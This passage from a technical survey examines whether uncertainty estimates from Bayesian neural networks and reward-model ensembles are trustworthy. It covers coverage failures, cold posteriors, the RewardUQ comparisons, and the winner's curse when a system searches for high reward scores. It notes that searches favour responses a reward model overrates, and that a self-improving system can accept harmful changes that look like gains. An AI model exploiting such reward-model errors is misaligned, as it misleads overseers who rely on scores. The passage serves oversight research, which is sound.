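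Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, so neither equality is exact for them. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish *training variability*, which comes from starting points and the order of the data, from *data variability*, which comes from having one finite dataset instead of another. Outside the special case, an ordinary ensemble measures only training variability. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, criticize physics papers that report ensemble variance as uncertainty when it has neither calibrated coverage nor a coherent meaning as a posterior. The same criticism would apply to an ensemble of reward models.

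### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues studied what mean-field inference and dropout lose when the data form two separate clusters. A good posterior should be more uncertain in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters themselves. They prove that these approximations often can't represent this extra uncertainty in networks with one hidden layer of *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

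With fixed first-layer weights, the variance of the output at input $x$ is

$$\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(b),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $\psi$ is the ReLU function, and $w_i$ and $b$ are the output weights and bias. Each squared term is convex in $x$, so their sum can't rise to a peak between two points. Correlations between the output weights would add terms that allow a peak, but both approximations leave these out.

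If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, dropout can give at most 0.1 anywhere on the line between them. Mean-field inference also allows the first-layer weights to vary, and its limit is 0.14 at some points in the gap. If the line passes through the origin, these include the points closer to the origin than either cluster. Both limits hold however wide the gap is.

To check that the model itself wasn't at fault, Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and also calculated the exact posterior of an infinitely wide version of the network. The two results agreed closely, and both gave much higher uncertainty in the gap.

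With two hidden layers, both approximations can in principle represent any continuous mean and variance, but in experiments training didn't find the right ones. Between the clusters, the standard deviations were often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. Training lost the right uncertainty even when it started from a solution that had it. A 95% interval made ten times too narrow contains about 16% of the exact posterior probability if its center is right and the posterior is normal.

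The researchers also used each method to choose which examples to label in a naval propulsion dataset. They started with 5 labels and added 50 more, one at a time, each where the method's variance was largest. The table gives the typical prediction error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer: chosen by uncertainty | One hidden layer: chosen at random | Four hidden layers: chosen by uncertainty | Four hidden layers: chosen at random |
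|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, mean-field inference never chose anything from the clusters nearest the center of the data, and it did far worse than random selection. An overseer who sends the most uncertain cases to human reviewers is using a similar rule, so a poor approximation could make those reviews less useful than random checks. (This is an inference from a regression problem.)

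*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a decades-old version of the Laplace approximation, which treats the network as linear near its most probable weights, estimated uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data far better than mean-field inference did. This method is harder to apply to large networks. The paper also found that the standard way of splitting common benchmark datasets doesn't adequately test uncertainty in these gaps, so a method could score well on the benchmarks and still estimate it poorly.

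### Cold posteriors

Better predictions don't necessarily come from a more faithful posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of an image classifier and a classifier of film reviews at different *temperatures* $T$:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto\big(p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

The Bayesian posterior has $T=1$. A *cold posterior* has $T<1$, which is equivalent to counting every observation $1/T$ times and sharpening the prior. Cold posteriors predicted best on both tasks. On the image task, $T=1$ did worse than even $T=1/10{,}000$, and worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

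Cooling narrows a posterior's intervals and can greatly reduce their coverage. If a normal posterior has 95% coverage at $T=1$, its intervals at $T=0.1$ are 32% as wide and have 46% coverage. At $T=1/10{,}000$, coverage is 1.6%. A developer who tunes the temperature for accuracy could therefore get very overconfident intervals. The opposite adjustment, giving the data less weight, helped Grünwald and van Ommen.

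Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether poor sampling explained the effect. They generated data from the prior of small networks, so that $T=1$ had to be best on average. Their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and $T=1$ gave the best predictions. They then found that a typical draw from the image classifier's prior gave high probability to the same few classes for every training image, which is unreasonable. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect.

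Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offer another explanation. Academic benchmarks have very reliable labels, but common priors allow for much more label noise, and cooling partly corrects for this mismatch. That argument would be weaker for a reward model, since people often disagree about which response is better.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, attribute the cold posterior effect mostly to *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of images. There is no simple way to count such copies when applying Bayes' rule. When the researchers turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. Augmentation can't explain the film-review result, since that experiment didn't use it. Izmailov and colleagues found $T=1$ best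 for the reviews too, but with a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so the prior may account for some of the difference.

### A much closer approximation

Izmailov and colleagues also computed the most precise approximation to a modern network's posterior at the time. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 processors, using the full training set at every step instead of small batches. For the image classifier, each sample from the posterior took 70,248 steps. The three runs together took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, whereas Wenzel and colleagues trained their ordinary network with 200 passes.

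The runs agreed well on predictions but less well on weights. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard check that compares variation between runs with variation within them. Some weights failed it badly, so the runs hadn't fully explored the posterior.

The researchers then used these draws as a reference for methods that need less computation, including *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics*, a sampler that uses small batches and omits the accept-or-reject step. They measured each method's distance from the reference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over test images.

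| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Distance from the Monte Carlo reference | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 0.074 (one run against the other two) | 70.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

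The ensemble was closer to the reference than mean-field inference was, although people often call ensembles non-Bayesian. But matching the posterior closely did not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar data. On images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the method that matched the posterior most closely was about as inaccurate as a single network and clearly worse than the approximations that need less computation.

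A linear model illustrates one way this can happen. Suppose a pixel has value zero in every training image. The data then contain no information about its weight, so the posterior for that weight equals the prior. If a corrupted image gives the pixel a nonzero value, each posterior draw adds a random amount to the score. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have set the weight to zero, so the corrupted pixel would not have changed the score.

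An overseer might welcome extra uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs even if accuracy falls. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether low confidence could identify images from another dataset. Given one familiar image and one photograph of a house number, the Monte Carlo average was less confident about the house number 88% of the time. The ensemble's rate was 85%, and a method designed to detect unfamiliar images reached 99%. An overseer who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar inputs may therefore do better with a dedicated detector than with a more accurate posterior.

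### Coverage of the exact posterior

Accuracy and closeness to a reference don't measure coverage. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which 95% intervals from Bayesian neural networks generally contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The shortfall can come from the approximation or from the posterior itself. Theorems about the exact posterior help separate these causes.

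In *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, Wang and Ročková (2020) fit a *sparse* ReLU network, in which most weights are zero, to noisy observations of an unknown function. The prior includes a distribution over which weights are nonzero. *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning* (2018) had proved that the posterior for such networks approaches the true function at nearly the best possible rate. Wang and Ročková build on this result to prove a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for the function's average over the observed inputs, which implies that the coverage of 95% credible intervals for that average tends to 95%.

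The average is a relatively easy target because changing one number, the final bias, raises or lowers all of a network's outputs. With noise variance 1 and 10,000 observations, the 95% interval is about ±0.02, however complicated the function is.

The theorem requires a bounded function, a fixed number of inputs $p$ and a smoothness level below $p$, though the analyst needn't know the exact level. A similar result for the function's average squared value also requires smoothness above $p/2$, or roughly 500 derivatives for a function with 1,000 inputs. Neither result covers the whole function or its value at one point, so an analogous theorem for a reward model would support an interval for average quality but not for the score of a particular response. Wang and Ročková leave computing the posterior in practice to future work.

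Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, do cover the whole function, with a method that is easier to compute. They train a network on half of the data and remove its last layer. They then treat the remaining network's outputs as fixed features and use the other half of the data to calculate a posterior for the weights that combine them.

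Their theorem gives honest coverage over a class of functions with known smoothness, but only if the credible ball's radius is multiplied by a constant times $(\log n)^3$. At $n=50{,}000$, $(\log n)^3$ is about 1,270. The network must also be sparse, training must come close to the best possible fit, and the features must be nearly uncorrelated with one another.

In simulations, Franssen and Szabó dropped some of these conditions and used ordinary training. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of two functions and several sample sizes. The table gives the results for the function with worse coverage.

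| Factor multiplying the radius | Coverage at $n=1{,}000$ | Coverage at $n=50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary 95% ball) | 0% | 0% |
| $\sqrt{\log n}$ | 83% | 0.3% |
| $\log n$ | 93% | 100% |

The ordinary ball also had 0% coverage for the other function at every sample size. Error in approximating the last-layer posterior could not explain this, because that posterior has an exact formula when the prior and noise are normal. It includes uncertainty about how to combine the features but not about the features themselves.

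Franssen and Szabó give an extreme example in which a network whose output is never negative gets a new final hidden layer, with a single unit that passes the output through unchanged. The network computes the same function as before, but its last-layer posterior now has only one uncertain weight and becomes far too confident. Reward models also usually have a final linear layer, so adding a posterior only there carries a similar risk, though these simulations don't show how large the error would be.

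### Transformers trained to make Bayesian predictions

In a newer approach, developers generate many artificial datasets from a prior and train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next outcome in each. This avoids calculating a posterior over weights. With enough capacity and training, the transformer's predictions approach those of Bayes' rule under that prior. LawZero's predictor has a similar aim.

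Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, studied TabPFN, a widely used model of this kind for tables of data. TabPFN outputs a probability for the next outcome, which mixes noise with epistemic uncertainty. The researchers separate the two by measuring how much the prediction changes as each observation arrives. If $g_k$ is the predicted probability after $k$ observations, their estimate of the epistemic variance after $n$ observations is

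$$\frac{V_n}{n},\qquad V_n=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n k^2\,(g_k-g_{k-1})^2 .$$

Coin tosses show why this works. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, Bayes' rule gives $g_k-g_{k-1}=(y_k-g_{k-1})/(k+2)$, where $y_k$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Multiplying the squared change by $k^2$ nearly cancels the denominator, so $V_n$ approaches the variance of a single toss. Dividing $V_n$ by $n$ then gives approximately the usual posterior variance.

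Fortini and colleagues measured coverage directly by drawing 50 new datasets from each of several known processes with ten input variables. The table gives results for bands that must contain the true probabilities at all test points at once.

| Type of data | Coverage at $n=200$ | Coverage at $n=500$ | Coverage at $n=1{,}000$ | Average width at $n=200$ and $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, "Linear" | 88% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 and 0.44 |
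| Gaussian, "Dependent" | 68% | 92% | 100% | 0.65 and 0.50 |
| Poisson counts | 48% | 62% | 96% | 0.11 and 0.18 |

The stated level was 95%, so the bands were badly overconfident in some small samples and conservative in some larger ones. With 50 datasets, a result of 96% is compatible with true coverage from about 86% to over 99%. The Poisson result improved because the bands widened when the data increased fivefold, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. Each process has one fixed truth, so good results on three processes don't establish honest coverage over a class of possible truths.

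The formula relies on assumptions about how TabPFN's predictions change, including how quickly they settle down. Fortini and colleagues checked these assumptions on a small transformer trained on coin tosses but couldn't check them on TabPFN. Earlier studies had found that TabPFN violates a basic property of exact Bayesian prediction, namely that the expected next prediction equals the current one.

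When the researchers left a gap in the inputs, the bands changed visibly in six of seven processes, which often doesn't happen with mean-field inference. But in two classification examples, the method gave low epistemic uncertainty far from the data. TabPFN's predictions there were close to an even split between the classes, and the method classed nearly all of that uncertainty as noise. A system that deferred to a human only when epistemic uncertainty was high would not defer in those regions.

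These results don't extend to fine-tuned language models. A direct test would need known true scores and a new round of fine-tuning for every redrawn dataset. With 50 datasets and an ensemble of five models, that means 250 training runs. Testing TabPFN requires much less compute because it takes each new dataset as input, without retraining.

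## Testing reward model uncertainty on held-out preferences

Nobody observes the true reward of a response, so developers can't count how often a reward model's interval contains it. They can use comparisons held out of training to check whether the model predicts people's choices, and whether it makes more mistakes where its estimated uncertainty is high. The score itself is harder to check because comparisons don't fully determine it.

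### What comparisons leave undetermined

Preference comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so each reward model in an ensemble can add a different constant to all its scores for a prompt. The models' scores then disagree in a way that looks like uncertainty. In the table, two reward models score two responses to one prompt, and the response with the higher mean score minus standard deviation is selected.

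| | Scores of the first response | Scores of the second response | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |
| Model 1 shifted down by 1, model 2 up by 1 | 1 and 1 | −0.2 and 1.8 | 1 and −0.2 |
| Each model centered at zero | 0.6 and −0.4 | −0.6 and 0.4 | −0.4 and −0.6 |

In all three rows, model 1 puts the first response ahead by 1.2 points and model 2 puts the second ahead by 0.8, so the predicted choices are the same. But the winner changes between the first two rows because of constants that no comparison could reveal. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that an ensemble's minimum and median are meaningless for the same reason.

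Their remedy is to add a small penalty to the training loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred, $y^-$ is the other one and $\eta$ is a small positive number. This pushes the two scores toward opposite values, such as 0.6 and −0.6, and leaves their difference free. In the third row, both responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the difference between them.

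Centering is only a convention that sets zero at roughly the average score of the responses people compared for that prompt. If all of them were harmful, the least harmful would still get a positive score. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on labels for individual responses, such as toxicity ratings, don't have this problem. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect the items. If annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for applying one cutoff to both.

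Models that give each response a normal distribution of scores also leave the scale undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes no predicted choice. They prove that two absolute labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for a high threshold, are enough to fix both the level and the scale. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. In the experiments, these labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so any errors in the labels carry over to the scores.

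Annotators' habits create a more serious ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who pay limited attention and partly follow default choices. If 73% choose the first of two responses, that response may be better by 1 point, or the two may be equally good and the annotators may lean toward the first by default. The paper proves that for any rewards, some set of defaults fits the data. More comparisons don't resolve this, and neither does a Bayesian prior, because the posterior keeps the prior's relative weights on explanations that fit equally well.

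### Whether disagreement tracks error

In an early test of reward model ensembles, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, but each had a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the data. The ensembles were used for *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label. At each step, the algorithm picked the comparison that looked most informative from 16 random ones, up to a total of 4,096. None of the selection rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

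To find out why, they needed to know the true preference probabilities. They trained one model on all the human labels, treated its predicted probabilities as correct, and drew artificial labels from them to train a new ensemble. This let them check the ensemble's disagreement on each comparison against its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members, and the highest was 0.36, with 42 members. They estimated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

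The ensembles' average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that disagreement between ensemble members predicted error poorly because shared pretraining had made them too similar. They studied only one task, with models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) reported a more encouraging result. In small experiments with a synthetic source of preferences and held-out prompts, disagreement within an ensemble was an informative sign of prediction error. Close calls may account for part of this link, since even a good model often gets them wrong. They also increase disagreement, because the same spread in score differences produces about eight times as much variance in the predicted probability near 50% as near 90%. Formenti and colleagues call the link heuristic, since the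 models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong preference or disagree while their average is right.

### Four methods on a common test

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four common ways to add uncertainty estimates to a reward model. Each method assigns each response a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define the bounds $r\pm\beta u$ for a chosen $\beta$.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty $u$ |
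|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | Spread of 20 small networks that all use the features of one frozen language model |
| LoRA ensemble | Spread of 8 *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra weights that modify the language model's layers |
| Dropout on an implicit reward | Spread over 20 dropout patterns, where the reward is based on how much fine-tuning raised the response's log-probability |
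| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation to the posterior of a final linear layer on a frozen language model |

The training loss for both ensembles can include the centering penalty. *RewardUQ* calls this penalty crucial, but the best settings found in the search omitted it for the small heads at several model sizes.

Suppose two responses score 1 and 0.2, each with $u=0.3$ and $\beta=2$. Their intervals run from 0.4 to 1.6 and from −0.4 to 0.8. The predicted probability that people prefer the first is 69%, with a lower bound of 40% from the first response's lowest score and the second's highest, and an upper bound of 88% from the opposite combination. A prediction counts as *confident* only if the two intervals don't overlap, so this one is unconfident.

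These bounds have no stated level such as 95%. The researchers set $\beta$ to 2 for the small heads and dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Half a standard deviation on either side of a normal posterior's mean holds only 38% of its probability. The Bayesian head's $u$ is also smaller than the posterior standard deviation. To save computation, its formula omits a weight of $p(1-p)$ for each training comparison, where $p$ is the predicted probability. That weight never exceeds 1/4, so omitting it at least halves $u$ wherever the data outweigh the prior, and the bounds on a score then hold at most 20% of the posterior probability. When the model compares responses, combining the extremes of two intervals partly offsets their narrowness.

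The researchers trained on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). They tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The underlying models were either general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

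To rank the results, they combined accuracy and confidence in one score. Let $W$ be the share of comparisons a model gets right, $CT$ the share that is confident and right, and $CF$ the share that is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{W+0.2\,(1-W)}-\frac{CF}{(1-W)+0.2\,W}.$$

The table applies it to three hypothetical models that are all right 80% of the time.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
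|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Bolder | 60% | 8% | 0.49 |
| Intervals of zero width | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

The cautious model ranks below the bolder one, which makes twice as many confident mistakes, and even below a model that is always confident. This trade-off may suit active learning, one of the uses the researchers had in mind. An overseer for whom each confident mistake is very harmful would rank the models differently.

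On RewardBench, no method was best in every setting, and results depended heavily on the starting model. The two methods with a frozen language model gained the most from starting with a Skywork reward model, and they did worse than the other two when they started with a general Qwen model. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads scored higher on UltraFeedback. Gains diminished as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence, because the rate of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they predicted anything else.

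A good starting model improves the scores, but a posterior over only the last layer leaves out uncertainty about everything learned from those 26 million pairs. The same omission ruined coverage in Franssen and Szabó's simulations.

### What a bound error below 0.01 means

*RewardUQ* also reports a calibration error for the bounds. The calculation groups comparisons into bins by their upper bound. In each bin $B_m$, it takes the average upper bound $\bar p(B_m)$ and the share $P(B_m)$ of comparisons in which people actually preferred the first response. With $n$ comparisons in total, the error is

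$$\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(P(B_m)-\bar p(B_m),\,0\big).$$

Lower bounds give the same number, because swapping the two responses turns a lower bound into an upper one. The error was below 0.01 for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models that the researchers examined in detail. This error is unrelated to coverage, so a value below 0.01 does not imply 99% coverage.

The formula penalizes a bound only when it is too low. A method that always gave an interval from 0% to 100% would have zero error, and so would a method with zero-width intervals if its average predictions were calibrated.

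Averaging can also hide failures. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 comparisons with an upper bound of 70%. The true probability is 90% for half of them and 40% for the other half. The average is 65%, so the error is zero, even though the bound is too low for 500 of the comparisons. An error of 0.01 could come from bounds that are 10 percentage points too low on a tenth of the data.

When choosing settings, the researchers first required a bound error of at most 0.01 on UltraFeedback validation data. RewardBench is a different dataset, so this requirement didn't guarantee the low values there, but they still come from models selected for low bound error. Across all the configurations, errors typically stayed below 0.04, though they rose sharply for the small heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

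Coverage for individual comparisons can't be measured with any formula if each comparison has only one label. A single yes-or-no label can't show whether the true probability lies between 40% and 88%. About 100 people would have to judge the same pair to estimate its probability to within 10 percentage points. The alternative is to use artificial labels with known probabilities, as in Gleave and Irving's second experiment.

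Absolute ratings allow a more direct test. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds intervals for ratings such as helpfulness scores. It distinguishes *marginal* coverage, an average over all responses, from *conditional* coverage, which must hold for each prompt and response. Intervals with 90% marginal coverage could contain the rating for nine-tenths of responses and always miss it for the rest. The paper reports neither kind of coverage for its experiments. It reports prediction error on the half of responses with the lowest uncertainty, where the new method had the smallest error on all three datasets. Even if coverage were measured, it would only show how often the intervals contain the ratings, which can share the biases of whoever gave them.

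### Posteriors in a small subspace

*Subspace inference* allows uncertainty about a whole network's weights, but only in a limited number of directions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, first train a network briefly and record how its weights move. They then write the weights as

$$\theta=\theta_*+Az,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the end point of that training, the columns of $A$ are the 200 main directions of movement, and $z$ has 200 entries. A normal posterior for $z$ needs a covariance matrix with only 40,000 entries. After each new comparison, an extended Kalman filter updates the posterior by treating the model as linear near its current estimate, without revisiting earlier comparisons.

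The researchers tested this method on 12 simulated control tasks with a budget of 60 comparisons each. On average across tasks, it predicted held-out choices at least as well as ensembles, dropout, a Laplace approximation and a last-layer sampler, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. Active learning worked better here than it had for Gleave and Irving. All five methods did at least as well with comparisons chosen to maximize expected information as with random ones. The networks were small and had no shared pretraining, which fits Gleave and Irving's explanation of their own result.

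There is less evidence on calibration. The method had the lowest calibration error of the five, but this was measured on only one task with three random seeds. Most labels came from simulated annotators with a known reward, so Zhou and Biyik could have counted how often posterior intervals contained the true reward differences, but they measured likelihood and calibration instead. The posterior also assigns no uncertainty to directions outside the 200 it covers, even when the data contain little information about them.

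None of the methods predicted choices well when the labels came from crowd workers. The researchers attribute this to different people's preferences forming several clusters, which a single normal distribution can't represent. They also say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models as large as today's language models. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) applies a related idea to low-rank adapters, so the approach isn't limited to small control networks.

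### Annotators who differ in reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do measure coverage of the reward itself, in simulations. Their annotators all share one reward function but follow it more or less consistently. An annotator with characteristics $x$ prefers response 1 to response 0 with probability

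$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(x)\,(r_1-r_0)}} .$$

If response 1 is better by 1 point, an annotator with $\sigma(x)=2$ chooses it 88% of the time, and one with $\sigma(x)=0.5$ chooses it 62% of the time. The researchers estimate the reward and $\sigma$ together and prove that the coverage of their confidence intervals approaches the stated level as the number of comparisons grows.

The proof assumes independent comparisons, a reward that is linear in known features, and an estimate that starts close to the truth. Part of $\sigma$ must be known in advance, because otherwise doubling every reward and halving $\sigma$ would predict the same choices. The features must also vary between paired responses in every direction, which rules out any feature that all responses to a prompt share. The assumptions therefore fix the level of the score.

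In simulations with a three-parameter reward and a stated level of 95%, coverage at four test points was 92% to 94% with 200 comparisons, 92% with 400 and 95% with 600. The simulations used one true reward, in a setting that matches the model.

The researchers then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The true reward is unknown for these comparisons, so they couldn't check coverage. Each participant contributed about 28 comparisons on average. If comparisons from the same person had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 3.7, and 95% intervals that assume independence would have roughly 69% coverage.

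Liu and colleagues calculate the interval for the difference between two responses' scores by adding the scores' variances, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. But both scores rely on the same estimated reward function, so their errors are generally correlated. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the interval is 3.2 times as wide as it should be. With a correlation of −0.9, it is too narrow, and its coverage is about 84%. The paper also gives an upper bound on the variance for responses that aren't independent, which would prevent intervals that are too narrow but make the wide ones even wider.

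The model also excludes the kind of hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, in which annotators want different things. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative $\sigma(x)$ as non-expert or even adversarial behavior. If a minority with recognizable characteristics consistently wanted the opposite of what the majority wanted, the model would give that group a negative $\sigma$ and count its choices as evidence for the majority's reward. More labels from the minority would then narrow the interval around that reward.

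## Testing reward model uncertainty after optimization

An interval that is reliable on held-out data can still miss the true reward most of the time once a system searches for high scores, because the search tends to find responses that the reward model overrates.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose a language model writes $N$ responses to one prompt and all of them have the same true reward. A reward model scores each response with an independent normal error that has mean zero and a known standard deviation $\sigma$. The interval from 1.96σ below the score to 1.96σ above it covers the true reward of a randomly chosen response 95% of the time. For the response with the highest score, the interval fails whenever the largest of the $N$ errors exceeds 1.96σ. Each error stays below that limit with probability 0.975, so coverage is almost exactly

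$$0.975^N .$$

The coverage of a two-sided 95% interval is 67% for the best of 16 and 8% for the best of 100. A pessimistic system uses only a lower bound, usually the score minus 1.64σ, and its coverage is $0.95^N$. The lower bound does worse because all of its misses are overestimates, which selection favors.

| Candidates $N$ | Coverage of the 95% interval | Coverage of the 95% lower bound | Average overestimate of the winner | Margin needed for 95% coverage of the lower bound |
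|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 1.64σ |
| 4 | 90% | 81% | 1.03σ | 2.23σ |
| 16 | 67% | 44% | 1.77σ | 2.73σ |
| 100 | 8% | 0.6% | 2.51σ | 3.28σ |
| 12,500 | about 0% | about 0% | 3.9σ | 4.46σ |

The last column grows slowly, so if an overseer knew σ and the errors were independent and normal, doubling the margin would be enough for a search through 100 candidates. In practice, σ is an estimate, and the errors may be neither independent nor normal.

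Equal true rewards are unfavorable for coverage. If one response is far better than the others, it is selected whatever the errors are, and coverage returns to 95%. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) calculated coverage for the best-performing option in a trial of several policies. The usual 95% interval had reasonable coverage with two options, but with 10 or 50, coverage could fall far below 95%. Economists call this problem the winner's curse, and decision analysts often call it the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006).

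Selection can inflate the measured gain of even a single candidate if the system accepts it only above a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a language-model system that modifies itself and keeps each change whose measured gain is positive. If a change lowers performance by 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the system accepts the change 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about 1.53 points, so the change appears, on average, to raise performance by about half a point.

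### The Bayesian reply

The intervals in the table use each score without adjustment, as a Bayesian with a flat prior would. The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian needs no correction for selection. The posterior already conditions on all the data, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity in advance or because of its high score.

The argument is correct. Suppose the true rewards and the errors are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1, so the posterior mean is half the score, as in the earlier one-observation example. The highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77, so halving the score removes the overestimate. The 95% credible interval still covers that response's true reward 95% of the time, even when it is selected from 12,500.

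But this coverage is averaged over the prior, so it depends on the prior and likelihood being right. If all 100 true rewards are zero, the same credible interval contains the winner's true reward only 76% of the time. An analyst could detect this particular mistake, because the scores would vary no more than noise alone would produce.

An error in the likelihood is harder to notice. Suppose the prior is right but the analyst thinks the error variance is 0.5 when it is 1. The credible interval covers a random response 87% of the time, which might seem like a minor shortfall. Coverage drops to 77% for the highest-scoring of 100 responses and 61% for the highest-scoring of 12,500, because the posterior doesn't shrink high scores enough and a larger search finds higher scores.

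The prior must also describe how the candidates' true rewards are related. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, simulated drug candidates whose true effects were independent, and found that observed and true effects were related in the same way for selected candidates as for random ones. When the candidates belonged to a class with a shared average effect, the two relations differed. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, derived the exact difference. In one of their examples, ten candidates share half of the variance in their true values, and the error variance is four times the total variance of the true values. If the highest score is 3.25, a posterior based on that score alone has a mean of 0.65. Taking into account that it was the highest of ten lowers the mean to 0.40.

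The same correction could matter for responses to one prompt, which probably share part of their quality. A Bayesian who used all ten scores and the right prior wouldn't need a separate correction, but one who scored each response in isolation would be too optimistic about the selected response. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), Dawid blamed unreasonable results after selection on a poor prior rather than on Bayesian updating itself.

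*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes another condition, from work by Mandel and Rinott. They considered an experiment that analysts see only if it produces at least two successes. If each experiment has a new success probability drawn from the prior, this filter doesn't change the Bayesian answer. If the probability is the same in every experiment, it does. A systematic flaw in a reward model resembles the second case, because the flaw stays the same from one prompt to the next while the search keeps returning to it. (Applying the result to reward models is an inference.)

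Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in neighborhoods of the 50 largest US commuting zones. The usual estimates for the top-ranked neighborhoods were severely biased in many zones. Empirical Bayes with a normal prior reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it, since the method corrects the winner's curse in general only if the prior matches the distribution of true effects. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, likewise warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the prior under selection.

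### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

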